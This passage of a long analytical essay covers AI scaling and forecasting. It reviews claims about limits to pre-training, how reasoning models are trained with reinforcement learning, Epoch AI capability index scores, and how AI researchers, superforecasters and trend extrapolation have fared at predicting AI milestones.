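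Chip supply may still limit how fast training runs grow. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year while capacity grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the world's capacity will double every year, which can't go on for long.

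### Altman's remark about giant models

In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at MIT that the era of giant models was ending and that "we'll make them better in other ways". Will Knight of Wired took this to mean that further progress would not come from making models bigger. According to The Decoder, Altman was making a narrower claim about the number of parameters. He compared the race to increase it to the race for faster clock speeds in the chips of the 1990s and 2000s. Phones now have much more powerful chips than computers had then, he said, but hardly anyone knows their clock speed.

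Altman was not predicting any shortage, or that more compute would stop helping. Chinchilla had already shown that a smaller model trained on more text could beat a larger one, so a company could stop adding parameters and still use more compute every year.

OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its main models, so outsiders can't check directly whether they stopped growing. They can check whether models improved in other ways by using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is of little use over several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how it built a similar index for mathematics. It assumes that:

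probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right 50% of the time, and a model one unit better is right 73% of the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Two models given different tests can then be placed on the same scale, as long as enough other models were given overlapping sets of tests. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A point has no meaning outside this scale, and two equal rises in score may not be equally useful.

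The first GPT-4 scores 126.2 on Epoch AI's list. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores 136.8 with about 20 billion parameters, fewer than the 175 billion GPT-3 had in 2020. Altman was therefore right that there were ways to make models better besides making them larger. But some small models learn from the outputs of larger ones, and OpenAI later built a larger model.

The best score rose only from 126.2 in March 2023 to 127.6 in April 2024, which fit a reading of the remark as a forecast of slower progress. It then rose to 136.6 by October 2024.

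### The press reports of November 2024

In November 2024 several news outlets reported that the leading laboratories were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from larger models. Much of the coverage concerned an OpenAI model code-named Orion, and some of it partly blamed a shortage of good new text. The reports were mainly about falling returns, unlike Pesenti's warning. Their claim was easy to test because OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was the company's largest model at the time, and it was not a reasoning model.

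GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, 11.4 points above the first GPT-4 and 8.3 above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain over the first GPT-4 came in just under two years, or about 6 points a year, the same as Epoch AI's long-run trend for models without reasoning. Larger pre-training runs were still producing better models. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released ten weeks earlier, had scored 142.7. GPT-4.5 was disappointing mainly because training models to reason had just turned out to be a better use of the money.

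Meta's Llama 3.1 models show more directly that returns to size can fall, since they come from one family and differ mainly in size.

| Llama 3.1 model | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 115.4 | 104 to 121 |
| 70 billion parameters | 125.5 | 120 to 127 |
| 405 billion parameters | 129.0 | 125 to 131 |

The gain per tenfold increase in size is about 11 points between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and less than 5 points between 70 billion and 405 billion. The uncertainty intervals are wide, so the true drop in the gain could be much smaller. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues also predicts that gains shrink when a model grows without much more training text.

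The reports were therefore partly right about pre-training, but they were a poor guide to overall progress. The best score on the index rose from 136.6 when they appeared to 153.1 a year later.

### Sutskever's change of view

Ilya Sutskever had been one of the most confident believers in scale, so people took notice in December 2024 when he told the NeurIPS conference that pre-training as then practiced would end. He said developers were running short of data, because computing power kept growing but there was only one internet, and they had already used much of it. He mentioned agents, synthetic data and test-time compute as possible next steps.

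When Sutskever said in 2024 that training data could no longer grow, he was not necessarily abandoning his 2014 guarantee, which had depended on a large enough training set. He went further in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, saying that the field was leaving a period of scaling and returning to one of research, though with much bigger computers. He argued that models generalize far worse than people do, and he did not expect simply enlarging them to change this. By then developers had overcome the three obstacles that his 2015 essay blamed for past failures, but he still thought something was missing.

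Sutskever had by then left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, which has much less computing power than the largest laboratories. That gives him a commercial reason to say that ideas matter more than scale, though he may have held this view first and started a company to match it.

His two statements are hard to judge because neither had a deadline. Developers still pre-train their models in 2026, but they add large amounts of synthetic text, so pre-training has changed since he spoke. In the year after the interview, the index rose by about 21 points, more than in the year before. That does not refute him, because a model can do very well on benchmarks and still generalize badly elsewhere.

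| Prediction | Limit | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pesenti, December 2019 | Money, and returns in some areas | Wrong about money, right that tenfold yearly growth could not last |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Money and chips | Right, though they started from too steep a trend |
| Altman, April 2023 | None; parameters as a measure of progress | Mostly right, but hard to check |
| Press reports, November 2024 | Returns and data | Partly right about pre-training, misleading about overall progress |
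| Sutskever, December 2024 | Data | Partly right, with no deadline |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | Returns | Open |

### How reasoning models are trained

Progress continued after the doubts about pre-training mainly because of reasoning models. Developers make these by training a pre-trained language model further. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three ways to do this: imitating good answers, learning from people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Reasoning models depend mostly on the last.

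In one common version, the model makes several attempts at a mathematics problem, writing out its steps each time. A program compares each final answer with the correct answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt scored 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to those differences. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. If checking its work leads to more right answers, the model will learn to do it more often.

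If all eight attempts fail, each one's score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time will succeed at least once in only about 4% of groups of eight, compared with 57% for a model that solves it 10% of the time. This kind of training therefore works much better on a model that is already fairly good, which is one reason it came only after large pre-trained models.

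OpenAI's chart from September 2024, included in Lambert's slides, shows o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rising both with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time per question (test-time compute). Sequoia Capital, summarizing an interview with o1's researchers, described this as a new dimension for improving AI. Returns diminish here too. On ARC, the preview version of o3 gained only about 5 points for every tenfold increase in test-time compute.

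Comparing an ordinary model with a reasoning model that has the same base or comes from the same model line shows the effect of reasoning training. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 base model.

| Ordinary model | Score | Reasoning model | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.1 | o1 | 142.7 | 13.6 |
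| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 |

At the old rate of 6 points a year, o1's gain would have taken more than two years and R1's about one. Google's early attempt with the method gained almost nothing.

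### Why reinforcement learning did better than expected

In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel asked John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill why reinforcement learning was working better than most people in the industry had expected a year earlier. 张 reports their answers in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese article on how far off self-improving AI is.

Millidge gave much of the credit to mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning when developers train the model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning. He thinks people have badly underestimated it, and that it takes the model about 80% of the way to the final result. If he is right, better data produced much of the improvement that people attribute to reinforcement learning.

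His other explanation is that learning by imitation is noisy. The model has to match every token of a worked solution, including thousands of arbitrary choices of wording, which obscure the few steps that matter. In reinforcement learning, the only signal is whether the answer was right. That gives at most one bit of information per attempt, and an average of only about 0.05 bits at a success rate of 0.5%. But all of that information is about getting the answer right, and after mid-training the model succeeds often enough to learn from it.

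O'Neill compared the process to a phase transition, such as water turning to ice. A model's success rate on one task can jump from 0.5% to 90%, but across dozens of tasks the jumps come at different times, so the average rises smoothly. Addition in GPT-3 followed the same pattern during pre-training. Anyone watching only one task would have seen no progress before the jump and might easily have concluded that the method was failing.

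Schulman recalled that in OpenAI's early days, people there suspected that predicting the next token would never lead to intelligence, because the important parts of a text contribute so little to the loss that noise would swamp them. They thought they would need a better objective, but next-token prediction worked. Schulman said that the most important advances often come from kinds of generalization that nobody had good reason to expect, such as the spread of skills from tasks a computer can check to tasks that are harder to check. If he is right, researchers' intuitions are likely to be least reliable about the most important advances.

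Reinforcement learning also has drawbacks. Schulman said that models become less varied after it, and reuse the same themes and character names in their stories. Millidge said that if developers keep training the same base model, its progress levels off, which is why they eventually train a new one. So pre-training is still necessary.

### A new idea or more scale

Some people conclude from this history that pre-training was stalling and a new idea restored progress, and others that scale kept working and developers simply applied it at another stage. SemiAnalysis supplied evidence for the first reading in 2025, when it noted that laboratories were using little compute for reinforcement learning compared with pre-training, despite the "incredible gains" it brought. One would expect a good idea to produce a large improvement with little extra compute. By January 2026 SemiAnalysis was stressing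 the second reading and wrote that "major capability gains are coming from ramping RL compute". Lambert likewise says that the most advanced post-training is becoming too expensive for most researchers, as pre-training already was by early 2023.

An experiment could separate the effects of scale and method. A developer would train two systems with the same total compute. One would use it all for pre-training, while the other, a reasoning system, would pre-train a smaller model and use the rest for reinforcement learning. Both would get the same amount of compute for each test question. If the reasoning system did much better, the improvement would be due to the method. The developer would then repeat the experiment with ten times the compute. If both systems improved equally, scale and method would be making separate contributions. If the reasoning system's lead grew, each would be increasing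 the benefit of the other, as happened with the transformer.

No laboratory seems to have published this experiment for its largest models. A rough substitute is to compare GPT-4.5, which had far more pre-training, with o1, which added reinforcement learning to an older model. o1 scored 5 points higher, but it also used much more compute on each question, so the comparison favors it. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and greater test-time compute all arrived within a few months of one another, making it hard to tell which of them mattered.

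Reasoning models may not have started the speedup. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated it to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. The scores of ordinary models fit that date. The best rose from 127.6 in April 2024 to 134.3 in October, more than twice the usual rate. This could be chance, since only a few models set records in that period and each score is uncertain by several points. In the same analysis, Epoch AI dated the speedup to October 2024 on METR's measure, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

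The companies also sped up at different times. In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the speedup of 2024 was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic took up later than OpenAI. Many people instead credit AI agents that help write Anthropic's code. If nostalgebraist is right, the scale of the reinforcement learning apparently mattered, since Anthropic had already released a reasoning model in February 2025, months before its speedup.

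This evidence suggests that the jump from GPT-4o to o1 came more from a new method than from scale. The later gains came more from scale, though how much is uncertain because data and training also improved. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o3 and GPT-5 on the same base as o1, with more reinforcement learning. The score rose from 142.7 to 150.0 in under eight months.

O'Neill's comparison with Moore's law fits both periods. The number of transistors on a chip seems to have grown smoothly, but engineers sustained that growth with a series of separate inventions, each of which eventually gave diminishing returns. He thinks that pre-training reached that point, and that reinforcement learning took over and now follows its own curve of diminishing returns. Patel asked whether the next invention would be harder to find than those since 2012, and O'Neill replied that anyone who knew the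 answer would nearly be able to build the invention. A forecaster who extends the trend is therefore assuming further inventions that nobody can yet describe. Such inventions have arrived since 2012, but that doesn't show that enlarging a fixed method would have worked as well.

### The trend in late 2026

Since September 2024 the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, scored 174, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is roughly 5 points above a line that starts at o1's score in December 2024 and rises by 14 points a year, or about four months ahead of it. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but warn that it is "just one data point". It does show that progress had not slowed by then. But OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to keep scaling reinforcement learning so quickly for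 one or two years, and that period is nearly over.

The trend may overstate overall progress. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability by fitting each curve to early results and checking how well it predicted later ones. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. All three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, models get five attempts to write working code for an unusual problem, without outside tools. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, though there was only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

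### Whether the AAAI result can be scored yet

In the AAAI survey published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Nearly two years later, people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. One small research organization can't represent the whole economy, but under Sarma and colleagues' definition this result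 is evidence against AGI having arrived.

The other difficulty is that the phrase "current approaches" is ambiguous. If it includes reasoning models, then the laboratories have mostly been scaling up current approaches since the survey, and have made a lot of progress by doing so. But respondents may have meant only larger pre-training runs. In that case the laboratories largely stopped testing their claim after GPT-4.5, and even if AGI arrived tomorrow, it would not show that they were wrong.

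The respondents might still prove right because of continual learning. O'Neill said that repeatedly updating a model in small steps on one company's work, using imitation or distillation, makes it lose older skills after a few hundred updates. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters less, so it preserves those skills but adds little new knowledge. If AGI has to learn a job the way an employee does, and this requires a method nobody had in 2025, scaling would not have been enough.

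The prediction made by the 76% therefore can't be scored as right or wrong. The question had no deadline, so the absence of AGI in December 2026 is only weak evidence in their favor. The index has risen by about 30 points since the survey, mostly through methods that already existed, which counts somewhat against them. The press version of their view, that current models were a "dead end", has held up less well. The respondents would clearly have been too pessimistic if a transformer trained only with the methods of March 2025, using any amount of compute, met employers' standards in most kinds of work.

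## How researchers' numerical forecasts compared with other forecasts

Unlike the AAAI respondents, some researchers have given dates and probabilities. These forecasts depend partly on opinions about scale, since someone who thinks larger models will be enough should expect human-level AI sooner than someone who thinks it requires a breakthrough. Two other ways of forecasting require little knowledge of AI. One is to ask superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accurate probability forecasts and are usually not specialists in the subject. The other is to extend a measured trend and ignore expert opinion.

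### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% in 2022, and superforecasters 2.3%. Their scores on the question are:

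experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If no system had reached gold, the experts would have scored 0.007 and the superforecasters 0.0005. Events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, so one question is poor evidence about a forecaster. For this reason, people average the score over many questions.

### Dates for machines that can do everything

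In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked authors at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked a smaller group the same about every occupation. Grace and colleagues give the combined forecasts:

| Survey | All tasks, 10% chance | All tasks, 50% chance | All occupations, 10% chance | All occupations, 50% chance |
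|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included the release of GPT-3. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

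In every survey, the 50% date for occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The people who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers, which may have made full automation seem harder. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

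The form of the question also affected the forecasts. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers from 2023. The median answer was 20 years among respondents asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines doing every task, but 30% among those asked for the chance within 20 years. If the two groups had agreed, as they should have, the second median would have been about 50%. When Grace and colleagues averaged each group's answers, the 50% date was 17 years away for one group and 34 for the other.

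Adamczewski combined the forecasts for tasks and occupations into one, which gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The press had mostly reported the tasks forecast, which had the earlier date of the two. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities between 1% and 60% for full automation by 2048.

Knowledge of the field doesn't seem to explain these differences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that in the 2016 survey, seniority and number of citations did not predict the dates people gave, but where they had been undergraduates did. Those who had studied in Asia put the 50% date 30 years away, and those in North America put it 74 years away. The published comparisons don't separate people who believed in scale from people who doubted it, so they can't show which group gave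 better dates.

Generalist forecasters disagree at least as much as researchers do, so anyone who trusts generalists still has to choose which ones. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median forecast in 2023 was that general AI would arrive in 2039. By 2025, the median had moved to 2031. The forecasting group Samotsvety said 2043, but superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave general AI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. These forecasts define general AI differently, and Metaculus's definition is easier to meet than the one AI Impacts uses.

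### Milestones that researchers forecast

Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. In 2016 AI Impacts also asked when each of 32 milestones would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve the milestone within a year if it chose to. Only 24 to 52 people answered for each milestone.

Levermore (2023) graded the researchers' forecasts after six and a half years. By his count, the researchers had expected about 9 milestones by then, and 10 had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had predicted every milestone 1.5 times sooner (0.29) or later (about 0.27). Levermore considered the forecasts fairly good.

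Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, but that is easy to beat because most of the milestones had not happened. Giving all 32 the same 28% chance, which adds up to nine milestones, would have scored 0.22. So the researchers were right about how many milestones AI would reach but only slightly better than this uniform forecast at predicting which ones. Randomly shuffling their forecasts among the milestones would score about 0.27 on average. Levermore shuffled them only once and happened to get a worse score, 0.31, which makes the researchers look more skilled than the average would. But his method probably understates their skill, because it rounds their probabilities down. If someone gave a milestone a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, he counted 10%.

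In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same survey in 2023 and found that the researchers had put six milestones too early and six too late. The median answer to one version of the question about when AI would write a good high-school history essay was 2023, which seemed exactly right. Grace and colleagues got 2026 when they combined both versions.

The 2022 survey did much worse. Alexander judged that AI had reached nine of its milestones, all earlier than the researchers had forecast. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. None could have been late, because the earliest forecast date was 2024 and Alexander was writing in 2023, but the errors were still large. A program had beaten professional poker players in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. About three months after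 the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five milestones that the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander's explanation is that people think about how many years away something is more than about a particular date. If a problem sounds moderately hard, they say it is five to ten years away, whenever someone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, a person who always says "six years" would move every date back by six years, while a person who stuck to a date would not move it. The median milestone moved back three years, halfway between the two. Grace and colleagues likewise compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved to later dates.

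Forecasts for a few mathematical and literary milestones moved the other way, but the mathematical milestones still came sooner than expected. The 2016 dates below combine both versions of the question, and the 2022 dates are Alexander's medians for one version.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Later forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2027 (made in 2022) | 2019 |
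| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2025 (2022) | 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | 2027 (2022) | Not by early 2023 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | 2027 (2022) | Not by early 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2050 | 2027 (2022) | 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2037 (2022) | Largely by 2026 |
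| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Not asked | 2050 (2023) | 2026 |

The Putnam is a very hard mathematics contest for university students in North America. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored higher on the 2024 contest than the best human entrant. That was about 25 years before the date researchers had forecast in 2016, but only two years before the date they had forecast in 2022.

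The milestone on theorems is harder to grade because it requires a system to choose its own theorems as well as prove them. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. People had chosen the problems, so the milestone isn't fully met, but the proving came decades earlier than the 2016 survey forecast. The median respondent in 2016 gave the full milestone a 10% chance by 2026. The 2023 survey put the 50% date at 2045, eight years after the 2022 date in the table, but the gap comes from different ways of combining the answers. When the answers are combined the same way, the 2022 and 2023 forecasts are almost identical.

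For the last milestone in the table, which was new in 2023, AI Impacts asked when a system given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, would solve one "without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues report a forecast of 27 years, the longest for any of the 39 tasks in that survey. Less than three years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. A mathematician says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. If he is right, people contributed to the solution, and a strict judge might not count it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November fits the milestone less closely, because Levent Alpöge of Anthropic guided Claude's approach for part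 of the way, as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Even so, two Millennium Prize problems were solved within three months, about 24 years earlier than forecast.

Progress on physical tasks was slower than researchers forecast. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022, but Levermore and Alexander both judged that none could by early 2023. AI also took longer than expected to master some video games. Researchers thought it would beat the best Angry Birds players by 2019, but Alexander found that it still hadn't by 2023. In 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years, so that forecast is not due until about 2040.

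Researchers underestimated AI progress in language, programming and mathematics, and overestimated it in robotics and some games. Developers had the most text to train on in the first group of subjects and, later, the most problems with answers a computer could check. Someone who asked where scaling would be easiest might have predicted this pattern better than someone who asked which tasks sound hard.

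### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley who helped create the MATH and MMLU tests, started a forecasting contest in 2021. Forecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind, most of them generalists, competed for prizes by predicting the best scores on these and two other tests in each of the following years. For mid-2022, they predicted a MATH score less than half the 50.3% that Minerva reached. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, by a smaller margin, but overestimated it on a test of how well image classifiers resist pictures designed to fool them.

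Steinhardt later made forecasts for mid-2023 and compared them with those of several groups. The Metaculus community did best, slightly ahead of Steinhardt. AI experts from the 2022 tournament came next, followed by the superforecasters and the Hypermind group, which both expected too little progress. Metaculus was the only one of the three generalist groups to beat the experts. The comparison covers only a handful of tests in one year.

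### Experts against superforecasters

The most careful comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, biological weapons, nuclear war, climate and existential risk. They made forecasts, worked in teams and tried to persuade one another, so their final answers weren't independent. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute has scored those.

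Four of these concerned how well AI would do on tests. QuALITY is a test of understanding long passages of text.

| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

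Both groups underestimated progress, and the experts were closer on all four questions. This is limited evidence that expertise helped, because four questions are a very small sample and these four aren't independent. Three are about language models and three are about tests that reward reasoning, so one surprise, such as the success of reasoning models, could have made several forecasts wrong at once.

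Another possible explanation is that the experts simply expected faster progress in their own fields than outsiders did, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

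The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. The two groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

#### Money and hardware

The tournament also covered two inputs to scaling. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compared the forecasts with a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra's model estimated when enough compute for transformative AI would be affordable.

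| Forecast | Superforecasters' median | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run | $35 million (by end of 2024) | $1 billion (2025) |
| Time for that spending to double afterwards | 8.4 years | 2.5 years |
| Operations per dollar | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 4.1 years | 2.5 years |

By 2023 the superforecasters' forecast for spending was already too low. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five months after the tournament ended, and Sam Altman said it cost over $100 million. That sum may include more than the compute for one run, but Hadshar also concluded from Epoch AI's estimates that the forecast was too low. Many participants had taken what they thought was the current cost and multiplied it by a modest amount. Their forecasts implied that the largest run would still cost only about $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI has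 measured spending growth of 3.5 times a year, and at that rate spending would rise from $100 million to $300 million in less than a year.

The hardware forecasts were also too low. By 2023, chips already gave more computation per dollar than either Cotra or the superforecasters had expected for later years. Some tournament participants had started from old data and unknowingly predicted that compute would become more expensive. The two forecasts differed partly because the tournament question covered retail prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get. Cotra's spending forecast may have been too high. When she revised her model in 2022, she lowered the odds of a $1 billion training run by 2025.

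These questions should have favoured practitioners, who know what training runs cost, but too few AI experts answered them for Hadshar to analyze their answers separately. The experts as a whole, including those on nuclear weapons and disease, were closer to Cotra's forecasts than the superforecasters were, by about a factor of ten. Both groups were small, and only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question.

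#### Longer forecasts from the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so short-term accuracy did not help to identify whose long-term forecasts to trust.

Some of the long-range forecasts were inconsistent. In a survey at the end of the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2100. They also gave a 3.75% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as that same growth. The event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100. Experts contradicted themselves by a wider margin, giving 10% by 2100 and 16% by 2070. Like the gap between tasks and occupations, this suggests that people were producing numbers on the spot.

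On a question that is still open, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years and should produce a better record. According to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, early results show that experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast it will advance. The fifth wave came out in February 2026.

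The institute does not seem to have published any scores for the panel by December 2026, so the panel's forecasts are not yet evidence about who is more accurate. One question asked people to predict how others would judge an outcome, and the institute has already had to revise its account of that question because readers could mistake the answers for respondents' own beliefs. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that a summary of the fifth wave oversimplified what superforecasters had said about AI beating them at forecasting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in whether AI can beat them. Both cases are reasons to read the exact question before quoting a percentage from the panel.

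### Whether simple extrapolation did better

Individual experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. A group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

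This result covers all 38 questions, many of which were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule does very well on whether a country will use a nuclear weapon, but it would have failed badly on the MATH benchmark. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of experts, superforecasters and extrapolation on the AI questions alone, and so few of those questions have resolved that such a comparison could hardly be conclusive.

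Alexander cites an analysis of a larger sample, 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. It compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past opportunities and s is the number of times it happened. If something could have happened in each of the past three years and never did, the rule gives it a 1 in 5 chance next year. Metaculus forecasts beat the rule on AI questions, but by less than on questions in general (0.88 against 1.25 on the measure used). AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or the AI questions on Metaculus may be harder ones.

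Researchers can also extrapolate from their own experience. In 2023 AI Impacts asked them how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If a researcher had seen a fifth of the distance covered in five years, the rest would take another 20 at the same pace. The median of these extrapolations was 19 years. When AI Impacts asked for forecasts directly, the combined answer was 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. The extrapolated figure is the shortest, even though it assumes a constant pace and 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. However, human-level performance in one area is easier to reach than in every task, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable.

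The accuracy of an extrapolation also depends heavily on which trend the forecaster extends. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend in MATH accuracy against model size and projected that an absurdly large model would be needed. The projection failed because developers soon changed things other than model size. Extending the growth in spending on training would have given a much better forecast than the superforecasters' modest multipliers.

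Even a sensible trend can stop holding. Extending the old rate of about 6 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index from the best score in April 2024 would have given about 143 by November 2026, but the actual record was 174. The experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in mathematics for much the same reason. None of these forecasts had allowed for reasoning models, which increased the rate of improvement.

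## How much weight researchers' intuitions deserve in a forecast

AI experts did better than superforecasters on a few questions about AI, but nobody has shown that they do better than extrapolating a well-chosen trend. When a researcher disagrees with a trend, how far a forecaster should move from it depends on what might be distorting the researcher's judgment and whether the researcher has had much chance to learn from mistakes.

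### Biases for and against scale

The likely sources of bias don't all favor the same side.

| Source of bias | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Valuing ingenuity over brute force | Against scale |
| Selling compute, or raising money to buy it | Towards scale |
| Running a company that can't afford much compute | Against scale |
| Working with small models | Against scale |
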